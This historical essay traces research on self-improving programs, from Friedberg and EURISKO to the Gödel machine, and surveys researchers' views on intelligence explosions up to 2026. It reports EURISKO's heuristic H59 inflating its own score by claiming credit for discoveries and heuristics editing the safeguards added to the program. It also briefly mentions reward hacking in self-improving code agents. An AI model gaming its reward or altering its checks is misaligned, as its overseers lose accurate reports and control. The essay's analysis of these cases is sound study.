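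The machine solved some extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Minsky blamed what he called the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which of many decisions deserves credit for a success. The value of an instruction usually depends on the instructions around it.

If a task needs four particular instructions, and a random guess at each is right one time in a hundred, a machine that gets feedback only on whether the whole program works will need about 100 million attempts on average (100 × 100 × 100 × 100). If it could check each instruction separately, it would need about 400. Friedberg's machine got feedback only on whole programs, but it assigned credit to individual instructions as if it had checked each one. It also changed one instruction at a time, and in a working program such a change usually makes either no difference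 or a huge one. Minsky compared this to a landscape of flat-topped hills, or mesas, where a climber who takes small steps finds no slope to follow.

A second paper, *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959), was more favorable to the machine. It compared versions with and without the scoring of individual instructions and concluded that the scoring can help a machine learn. Minsky disagreed. The machine remained slightly worse than chance even when people had given it some useful instructions to start with, and he thought the improvements had worked only by making the search more random. He did see real success in the final experiments, which split a problem into parts and solved them one after another, but these didn't use the scoring.

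### Samuel's weights and the General Problem Solver's tables

Samuel's checkers program, which he and Wiener argued about in 1960, got far more information out of each game. It rated a position by its weighted features, then rated it again by looking several moves ahead. If the two ratings differed, the program adjusted its weights to bring the first closer to the second. It could therefore learn at every move instead of waiting to see who won.

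Minsky called Samuel's checkers program the outstanding example of a program that matched average human ability at a game. But Samuel had to supply the features, because he had no satisfactory way to make the program invent its own. It used 16 at a time and could replace a weak one with another from a reserve list of 22. Once it had found good weights for the best features on the list, it had little left to improve.

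Samuel also decided how fast the program learned. Each new result initially counted for 1/16 of a running average, and that share fell in stages to 1/256, so the weights changed quickly early on and more slowly later. The program improved its play, but its learning method stayed fixed. If it had adjusted this schedule itself, it would have been doing meta-learning in a small way.

Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw came closer to changing the method. Their first well-known program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in logic and could use them to prove new ones. They tried several ways to improve its search, including having it learn which earlier theorems had been most useful. Minsky reported that none of these greatly improved its general efficiency.

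Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked in a table for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. People wrote the table for each new subject. In 1960 the three men proposed that the program improve its own tables by treating a table as an object to transform and a better table as the goal. The same method would then solve problems and improve the means of solving them. Minsky described a similar idea in 1966, when he wrote that a program could treat self-improvement as another problem. The 1960 proposal was a sketch, and it did not explain how the program would recognise a better table without trying it on many problems, each of which might take a long search.

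### AM runs out of discoveries

Lenat, who later started the Cyc project, took up the subject in the 1970s with a doctoral project at Stanford called AM, for Automated Mathematician. The journalist George Johnson described it in a profile of Lenat's work, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat gave AM 115 basic concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to begin work on any new concept by collecting examples. AM modified and combined concepts, looked for examples of the results, and spent more time on whatever its heuristics rated as interesting.

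With no further instruction, AM arrived at numbers, addition and multiplication. It found that some factorizations have just two factors, looked for numbers that can be factored only that way, and so reached the primes. It then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to run out of good concepts, and defined such things as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

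Lenat worked out why several years later and explained it in *EURISKO*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing these programs. For example, the definition of a set of sets mentions "set" twice, and replacing both with "list" gives the definition of a list of lists. Mathematicians had inspired the design of Lisp, so small edits to Lisp code often produced sensible mathematics. As AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and similar edits then mostly produced nonsense. Lenat admitted that this explanation made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked".

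Ken Haase, an MIT researcher who rebuilt parts of AM, gave another reason in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argued that a discovery program can keep going only if the concepts it produces are in a form it can use to produce more. AM reached numbers through a heuristic that turned every list into a row of identical tokens, so that two lists of the same length became equal. Lenat named these rows "Numbers". The heuristic recognised only a few kinds of simple change to lists, and the rows of tokens had no further structure for it to work on. AM therefore never used the heuristic again after this step, which was its most impressive.

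In a broader criticism of AM, G. D. Ritchie and F. K. Hanna compared the descriptions in Lenat's thesis and could not tell exactly how the program stored its rules or how some important ones ran. If they were right, nobody could judge from the thesis how much of the result came from general heuristics and how much from special-purpose code. Lenat accepted that parts of the thesis were sloppy and agreed with their plea for better reporting, but he maintained that the control program worked as he had described it and that only some of the rules lacked detail. He said AM's code had about 150 rules instead of the 243 listed because he had written some groups of rules as single blocks.

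### EURISKO

AM could not change its heuristics, most of which dealt with sets and helped little with numbers. To solve this, Lenat wrote a second program, EURISKO, which treated heuristics as concepts like any others. It stored each heuristic as a record with labelled slots for its conditions, actions and "worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic that generalised mathematical concepts could now also generalise heuristics, including itself.

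For some years this produced terrible results. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, often more than a page long, and editing a page of code at random usually ruins it. Lenat and his colleagues gradually divided the two parts among dozens of narrower slots, so that the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. The same editing operations then began to produce valid heuristics. EURISKO learned to define some new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people had done most of the redesign that made the program work.

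Lenat tried EURISKO in eight fields. The table shows the three for which he reported the most computing time.

| Field | What people supplied | Computing time | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory and number theory | About 200 concepts and 50 heuristics | About 500 hours | 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000, of which 11 were useful heuristics and 7 were new kinds of slot |
| Fleets for a war game | 146 concepts | 1,300 hours | Two tournament victories |
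| Three-dimensional computer chips | Components and ways to combine them | More than 10,000 hours | A simple device that computes two logical functions at once |

The war game was Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them and tried to explain each result with a new design rule. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Lenat entered it in the national tournament in July 1981 and won, although he had never played the game.

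Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. In the game, the first hit on a ship's crew reduces it to the next lower power of ten, so a ship with 370 people is left with 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year. But EURISKO still had a general heuristic from 1981, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, which helped it quickly find a new fleet that won again. The organisers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

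This second win is the best evidence that EURISKO had become better at improving, since what it learned in one year made the next year's search faster. It is hard to say how much faster without comparing it with a run that started from nothing under the new rules. The two games were also very similar, and Lenat intervened throughout. He reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, deleting heuristics he considered wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone.

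### How one heuristic altered another

Lenat described one case in enough detail to follow how EURISKO edited its own heuristics. The case began with a heuristic he labelled H12, which, like the others, had two sets of conditions. EURISKO first checked quickly whether H12 was potentially relevant to the task. If it was, EURISKO ran a slower check of whether it was truly relevant.

H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic was to try generalising any operation that had succeeded many times, so EURISKO added generalising H12 to its list of tasks. When it reached that task, a third heuristic replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick check with OR. EURISKO now had a second version, H12′, that passed the quick check if any one of the conditions held.

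Suppose that H12 had two independent conditions and that each held in 10% of 1,000 situations. With AND, H12 would pass the quick check about 10 times (10% of 10%). With OR, H12′ would pass about 190 times (10% plus 10%, less the 1% counted twice). If the heuristic were truly relevant only in the 10 situations where both conditions held, H12′ would lead to about 180 extra slow checks and no extra successes. Lenat likewise reported that H12′ appeared potentially relevant much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, and that its quick check took about as long.

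EURISKO's records showed that the change had been a mistake, and the program deleted H12′. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic, another was never to generalise the quick check, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and tracked how well each one worked. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

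This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, because EURISKO changed how it would change heuristics in future. But H12 ended no better than it started. EURISKO had learned to avoid one kind of useless edit, which saves time only if the program would otherwise have kept making it. Rules like this make a search less wasteful, but they do not supply the better heuristics the search is supposed to find.

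Improving heuristics also took a lot of work. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, since the program may have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic helps. The heuristics that worked best tended to be specific, so a rule about armour, for example, was no help in number theory. The most general methods applied everywhere, but few of them had ever produced a useful result. Gains in one field therefore did little to speed up progress in the next. In mathematics, EURISKO found one useful heuristic for every 45 hours of computing, but none of them was a powerful new heuristic for mathematics.

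EURISKO also had access to much of its own program. It found that one Lisp test of equality was faster than another and substituted the faster one in its own code. This occasionally helped, but most of these substitutions introduced errors because the two tests do not always give the same answer. Lenat had stored the program's control procedure as editable concepts so that EURISKO could improve it too, but every attempt had ended in bugs. He concluded that a large program is carefully engineered and that almost any random change damages it.

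### The rule that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so valuable. When they watched it closely, they found that whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rated heuristics partly by what they had discovered, so H59's worth kept rising although it had discovered nothing.

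This was hard to prevent because heuristics could edit any safeguard that Lenat added to the program. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of EURISKO could not modify. Another new heuristic was to remove all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was itself machine-written, and EURISKO happened to remove it early on, which solved the problem.

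In his 1972 letter, McCarthy worried about a machine that controls the person who rewards it instead of doing its job, though he thought existing efforts were too primitive to be dangerous. H59 showed much the same fault in a program far too weak to do any harm. The fault did not require intentions, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will also keep unwanted ways of raising the score. Researchers could have studied this in the early 1980s by varying what a program was able to edit and counting how often such rules appeared. Lenat presented the case in the field's leading journal as a strange bug.

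### Schmidhuber's programs and the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber worked on the subject for longer than anyone else. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026), he traces the work back to his 1987 diploma thesis, which used genetic programming. This method makes random changes to a collection of programs, keeps the ones that perform best, and repeats. Schmidhuber applied it to itself, so that the programs that made the changes also evolved, as did the programs that changed those, and so on.

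In 1994 Schmidhuber proposed a learner that runs continuously and is never reset. It chooses instructions according to a set of probabilities, and some instructions change those probabilities, so the learner can alter how it alters itself. To decide which alterations to keep, it compares how fast it has collected reward since each one. Suppose it has averaged 2 points an hour over its whole run, 3 since its first alteration and 2.5 since its second. It keeps the first for now, because 3 is higher than the overall average of 2, but undoes the second, because 2.5 is lower than 3.

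Because this test covers everything that happens after an alteration, it credits early alterations that make later gains possible. This improves on Friedberg's scoring. But the test shows only that reward came faster after an alteration, which might be due to luck or an easier environment. Schmidhuber writes that the method worked well in challenging experiments, at a time when computing cost 100,000 times as much as in 2026.

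He also built neural networks that could inspect and change their own learning procedure. In such a network, a program is a set of numerical connection strengths, and changing these slightly changes the output slightly. A standard calculation can therefore show which small changes would improve the program. This gave the search guidance that Friedberg's machine lacked, although the calculation itself was a fixed procedure that people had written.

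Schmidhuber's most ambitious design was the Gödel machine of 2003, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call it the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

People give the machine an initial program, a formal description of its hardware and of what they know about its environment, and a measure of success. One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for a proof that installing some new piece of code now would score higher on that measure than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. When it finds one, it installs the new code, which may include a new way of searching for proofs. The comparison accounts for better rewrites that might be found later,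 so a rewrite that passes the test is also better than waiting, provided that the initial description is true.

This rules out H12′, which EURISKO could reject only after trying it. But it requires an enormous search. There are about 10³⁰ possible rewrites that take 100 bits to specify, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Finding a proof about each one would take even longer. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can always decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. The Gödel machine may therefore never find a proof for some good changes, although it never has to accept a change it cannot prove to be good.

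The Gödel machine also bears on the risk argument. Each rewrite has to help by the machine's current measure of success, so a competent Gödel machine would not drift from its goal through careless changes. But this protects only the goal that people wrote down, and Wiener had warned in 1960 that this may differ from the one they want.

### Search, evaluation and computing power

The programs had much the same difficulties, although their designs differed greatly. There were always far too many possible changes to try them all. Haase pointed out that a program that combines only its original concepts soon runs out of things to try, while if it also combines its results, the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 100 concepts and a rule that joins two at a time, there are 10,000 possible combinations. If the program keeps all of them, the next round offers about 100 million. It therefore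 has to be selective, and Lenat supplied most of the judgement about what to select in AM and EURISKO.

A program also needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Games provide one, which is why so many of the successes involved them. Lenat advised against fields where a program can't run or simulate its own experiments, and noted that a simulator limits what the program can find. A program that tests its ideas in a simulation of Newton's physics may discover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. Good's machine would need a test of general intelligence, which nobody had. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) explains that a change that makes a general system better at one thing may make it worse at another, so it is hard to say whether the system has improved.

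More computing power would have helped with some of this. Schmidhuber estimates that computing cost about 100 million times as much in 1987 as in 2026. At that rate, EURISKO's 1,300 hours on the war game would have cost as much as 130 billion hours today, though comparisons over such a long time are rough. A faster computer would have let Lenat run far more battles and test far more heuristics, but it would also have let H59 raise its score sooner. Nor would it have solved the problem of working out which instruction deserved the credit in Friedberg's machine. Minsky had already warned that better hardware alone could not solve the search problem, since a full search of chess involves some 10¹²⁰ choices of move.

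Gains can run out even when search and evaluation are easy. Yampolskiy gives the example of running an optimiser, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would have no changes left to make. The optimiser gets faster, but it can still make only the kinds of improvement that people programmed into it. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that got steadily better at improving itself.

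### Had the work ever stopped?

Schmidhuber is right that the technical work continued. His list runs without a long break from 1987 to 2026, and Lenat began EURISKO in 1976. He is also right that Good offered no algorithm, while Schmidhuber and his colleagues published many. But the list is mainly his own group's work, so it does not show how many other people were interested, and he himself writes that the subject became "hot" only in the 2010s. His definition of true recursive self-improvement is also strict. It requires a program that can change its own learning method in any way a computer allows, which excludes systems that only adjust a few settings. By that standard Samuel's program does not count, and the field did even less work on self-improvement than a looser definition would suggest.

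Few people tried to build on AM either. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, found that very little work had followed this apparent breakthrough, and that other people had trouble repeating or extending it. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done the studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. That is a little unfair to Lenat, who spent years on this question, and to Haase. But Haase thought Lenat's persistence was unusual in a field where researchers normally dropped a project after "a brief moment in the limelight".

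In the early 1980s, a young researcher could work openly on programs that improved themselves. The Office of Naval Research and ARPA, both military agencies, paid for EURISKO along with Xerox. Simon, a founder of AI, helped condense AM's heuristics for use in the new program, and the field's leading journal published it at length. Neither sponsors nor professional norms kept the technical aim out of the field, which is hard to explain if the whole subject was disreputable.

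Hardly any of this work dealt with an intelligence explosion or with control. Minsky opened his 1961 survey with a visitor to Earth who hears that machines must be restrained "lest they overwhelm us". He thought intelligent machines might well dominate the era ahead, but wrote that "our purpose is not to guess about what the future may bring" and turned to search methods. Lenat's 1983 conclusions were about which fields suit a discovery program and how to represent knowledge in it. He planned to concentrate next on computer chips, so a program that rewrote its own heuristics would help design computer hardware. This was a modest version of the loop Good had described, but Lenat treated it as a promising application. Haase did connect AM to superintelligence, writing that it had "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep". He was explaining the excitement about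 AM, and he added that no generation of super-mathematicians had followed.

The engineers may have kept quiet about an intelligence explosion because their own results gave them little reason to expect one. Their programs typically made quick gains and then stalled. AM, for example, defined a class of numbers that are both odd and even, which has no members. These results support the sceptics' view of the forecast better than anything the sceptics published at the time.

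But part of the forecast could have been tested on these same programs. Good had left open whether improvements become harder to find faster than the machine gets better at finding them. AM's success rate fell from 62.5% to below 10% while its heuristics stayed the same, which is a rough measure of how much harder improvements became to find. EURISKO could have shown how much a program gets better at finding them. Lenat reported that it found 11 useful heuristics in 500 hours of mathematics, but not when it found each one, which would have helped readers see whether the early ones brought the later ones sooner. He could also have repeated the run with the new heuristics removed. Such results would have been weak evidence about much more capable machines, but they would have measured, for one program, the quantity that Solomonoff had to assume in 1985.

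*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys self-improving systems from 2025 and 2026. These systems start instead from large language models that already contain a great deal of programming knowledge. The models propose changes to their own instructions, tools, code or training, and the systems keep the changes that do well in tests or with human or AI judges, without requiring a proof.

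## What changed after 2009, and which explanation it supports

In 2009 the AAAI panel that Horvitz chaired reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Horvitz co-wrote, urged governments to prepare for one. The years in between are a test of the four explanations, because each predicts that a different change would end the field's neglect of the subject.

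If the idea came too early, researchers should have taken it up when machines gained new abilities. If funding discouraged it, attention should have grown after new money arrived, or money that didn't depend on the old sponsors. If professional norms kept it out, others should have taken it up after prominent people spoke out in its favor. If researchers ignored the argument because it was weak, they should have rated it more highly once somebody improved it. All of these things happened after 2009, so choosing between the explanations depends on the order of events and on what researchers said anonymously.

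### Machines that could see

In 2012 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest for programs that label photographs. The network's five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the next best program. Similar networks greatly improved speech recognition at about the same time. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go.

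The best first-hand account of how these results changed opinion is *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides by Selman from about five years after the panel he chaired with Horvitz. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside AI, were "too alarmist". Five years later, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had come to think that progress was speeding up dramatically.

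Selman's main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had written programs for reasoning, search and planning assuming that something else would "somehow" tell the program what was in front of it. Robots could not really see or hear, and he wrote that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once perception worked, all these older techniques became more valuable because they could use its output.

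He also listed larger engineering teams, crowdsourced data, and commercial interest from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu "at a scale never seen before in our field". He noted that the core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He added that researchers in the field had not predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks.

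Selman's account is good evidence for the view that the idea had come too early. He had helped write the panel's sceptical report, and he did not cite a better version of Good's argument as a reason for changing his mind. However, the new systems could recognise photographs but not design machines, so their results changed how fast researchers thought the field was moving without testing the forecast of an intelligence explosion. Selman may also have left out less flattering reasons, since few scientists would admit to changing their minds because a famous colleague or a rich donor had made a subject respectable.

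### A book, a meeting and new money

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the word "recalcitrance" for the difficulty of improving a system, a quantity that Good had left out. The rate of improvement is the effort that people and machines put into improving the system, divided by its recalcitrance. Bostrom could not measure the effort or the recalcitrance, so the book made the argument clearer without settling whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

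General AI was still a minority interest in those years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, wrote that only "a small minority" thought it was time to pursue it directly. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a 2022 essay defending MIRI's early work, recall that around 2013 people usually claimed that general AI was impossible, could not exceed people by much, or would naturally be good.

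In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with dangerous technologies, held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about superhuman machines. Russell, Horvitz and Selman signed its open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications.

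The number of applications suggests that researchers were willing to work on safety once somebody offered to pay for it, which supports the funding explanation in its simplest form. But most of the projects dealt with topics such as verifying software or learning what people want, and few with an intelligence explosion. The grants also came three years after the photograph contest, so they cannot have started the change. Commercial money also came after the contest. Google bought Hinton's small company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014, and then paid for many of the later results.

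### What researchers said in confidence

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides the earliest good measure of what ordinary machine-learning researchers thought. In May and June 2016, the survey team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 replied, most of them academics. The survey was confidential and the invitation did not mention its subject, so the respondents were less likely to be mainly people with strong views. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the survey, so the new money also paid for some of the evidence about its own effects.

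One survey question presented a version of Good's argument: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half of them gave it at least roughly even odds, although the field's journals had published very little about it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers had examined the argument and found it worthless.

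Respondents also considered Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Grace and colleagues found that 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% considered work on it less valuable at the time than work on other AI problems. McCarthy had taken much the same position in 1972. Respondents had no sponsor or referee to fear when they answered, so the result suggests that many of them sincerely thought it was too early to act.

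Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in autumn 2023, after a smaller survey in 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Both surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stricter standard than human-level AI.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
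| Median chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | slightly under 70% | 70% |

Researchers' median opinion of the intelligence explosion argument did not change in the seven years after 2016. Writers kept refining the argument during that time, but their refinements do not seem to have changed many minds. Bostrom's book may have persuaded some researchers before 2016, but nobody had asked a comparable group about the argument before the book appeared, so there is no earlier result to compare.

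The survey results also count against the view that the topic stayed marginal because it was too early. Support for safety research rose mainly between 2016 and 2022, when the expected date of human-level AI moved by only one year. Between the last two surveys, that date moved 13 years closer, but support hardly changed. If researchers became concerned because they thought human-level AI was near, support should have risen most when the expected date moved closer.

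Respondents to Michie's 1972 poll gave a median estimate of fifty years until human-level AI. In a 2016 poll, researchers saw a 50% chance of a harder milestone within 45 years. Both groups thought the goal was about equally far away, so perceived distance also makes it hard to explain why discussion faded after the first poll but grew after the second.

Selman's explanation is compatible with this comparison, because he was describing the speed of progress more than how much work remained. In the 2016 survey, about two thirds of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Researchers in the mid-1970s, by contrast, were finding their problems harder than they had expected. People may take more interest in where a field is heading when they can see it making progress, even if they think its goal is decades away.

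All these figures are uncertain. Only 21% of those invited replied in 2016 and 15% in 2023, and small changes in wording produced large changes in the answers. In 2023, researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The surveys are better evidence of changes over time, because the questions were nearly the same each time.

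### The public statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Russell signed it, and so did Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning. Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

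If high-status insiders set the field's norms, these statements should have had a large effect. But support for safety research was only slightly higher in the 2023 survey, conducted a few months after both statements, than in 2022. Most of the increase had come before Hinton spoke. The statements may still have made it easier for researchers to discuss the subject under their own names, which a confidential survey would not detect.

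The insiders' warnings are also hard to treat as a separate cause. Hinton said the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind, so his warning was partly an effect of technical results. He and Bengio could already have spoken out in 2013 without anyone's permission.

### The risk argument and the technical aim part ways

The one-sentence statement did not mention machines that improve machines, and by then some people who accepted the risk argument had lost interest in that idea. Soares and Bensinger wrote their essay because people at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy kept asking why MIRI had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement. People had made deep learning systems powerful by giving them more data and computing power, and the systems had not needed to understand or rewrite their own code. Soares and Bensinger conceded that people might "fumble their way" to very capable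 AI before it did much to improve itself, but they still thought Good's conclusion was correct.

The technical aim returned a few years later, for practical reasons. In April 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop on models that learn from data they generate themselves. In *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision*, Setlur, Kang and colleagues presented self-improvement as a solution to a data shortage, explaining that the supply of good text on the internet was not growing fast enough to train larger models.

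In April 2026 the same conference held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro with recursive self-improvement in its title. Foom, an online magazine, reported that it was the first formal workshop on the subject and that the organisers expected more than 500 people. The workshop abstract (ICLR, 2026) described the idea as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems" and the aim as discussing it "without hand-waving". Schmidhuber was one of the organisers, and Tencent and Meta sponsored the event.

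The workshop accepted 110 papers. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 106 of them, on subjects ranging from robot control to recommender systems. Judging by the titles, only about three deal with safety or misaligned goals. One of these is about reward hacking in self-improving code agents, much the same fault that EURISKO's rule H59 had. The workshop's abstract divided the subject into five headings, none of them safety, although the ICLR (2026) call for papers added "alignment, security, and safety" as a sixth.

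David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher in Montreal, told Foom that the workshop was "unconscionable" and that researchers were treating the subject like "some random, arcane math problem". Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could have made the emphasis on safety clearer. But he said recursive self-improvement was at an early stage and they wanted to encourage many methods.

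The workshop is strong evidence that the technical aim had become an ordinary research topic, but weak evidence that academics had taken up the risk argument. The term had also become looser. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI that improves a model, while others reserve it for AI that works on its successor fully autonomously. Some of the apparent growth in the subject is probably existing work under a new name.

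### The companies pursue the goal openly

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread widely in June 2026, after Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing most of the company's code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that other companies joined in. OpenAI announced that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened a laboratory to work on it. Critics called these announcements marketing, and one analyst noted that the latest very large startup investments had gone to companies working on recursive self-improvement.

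By September, according to Fortune, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern". The explainer also quotes John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, who thought that companies had been doing a kind of recursive self-improvement for years by using each generation of models to help write the code for the next.

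Unlike most of the workshop's papers, the companies' statements often combined the aim of building self-improving AI with a warning about it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and also co-wrote the September paper with Horvitz, Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to be required to report incidents and governments to have ways to pause some AI work. Yet *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) observed in October that the companies were working to build the kind of AI they warned about.

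Researchers in general had also become more worried. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only about 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

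### Company staff and academics

Interviews from August and September 2025 show how differently people discussed the subject in companies and universities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, how often their colleagues talked about it, and what should be done about the risks.

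Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, such as whether there would be enough computing power. The sample is not representative of the field. The interviewers chose seven participants because they had published on relevant subjects and found ten others through personal contacts, and one of the three authors is Krueger, who condemned the ICLR workshop.

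The contrast between the companies and academia is more informative. Everyone at the leading companies said that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement with colleagues and were encouraged to do so. Academics often said that they had given the subject little thought. One doctoral student said that anybody who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". McDermott had used a very similar word in 1976. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

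This first-hand testimony shows that ridicule could still discourage academics in 2025, when the subject was far more respectable than in 1995. Similar testimony about norms is scarce for the 1990s and 2000s. One interviewee also said that people in universities could not discuss the subject or they would "lose funding or something", but the speaker worked at a company, so this is second-hand evidence about academics' fears.

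Field and colleagues report several possible reasons for the contrast. A former company researcher thought that people inside the laboratories had seen firsthand how fast the models improved and had watched earlier objections fail. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The interviews do not show which of these causes matter, because a researcher who moves from a university to a company changes employer, colleagues and access to new models all at once. The four who had left companies had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but four people are too few to show whether incentives had shaped their views.

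### Which predictions hold

The order of events best supports technical results as the explanation, since they came before the new grants, the main public statements and the change of mood that Selman described. This explanation best fits interest in the aim of building self-improving systems, because workshops on the subject appeared once language models could write and test code. It fits interest in the risk argument less well, because researchers' support for safety work rose during years when their forecasts hardly changed.

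The new money came too late to have caused the first change of opinion, but it paid for people to work on safety full time and for surveys of what researchers thought. By 2026 investors were rewarding talk that sponsors in the 1970s would have punished. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" and notes that Anthropic was about to go public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This supports the claim that sponsors influence how loudly researchers make a forecast, though it is weaker evidence of whether they believe it.

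Norms explain the gap between private opinion and published work better than they explain the timing of the change. In 2016, half the respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least an even chance of being correct, but few had written about it. They may have kept quiet to protect their reputations, or they may have had nothing to add. The interviews make the first explanation more plausible for some academics.

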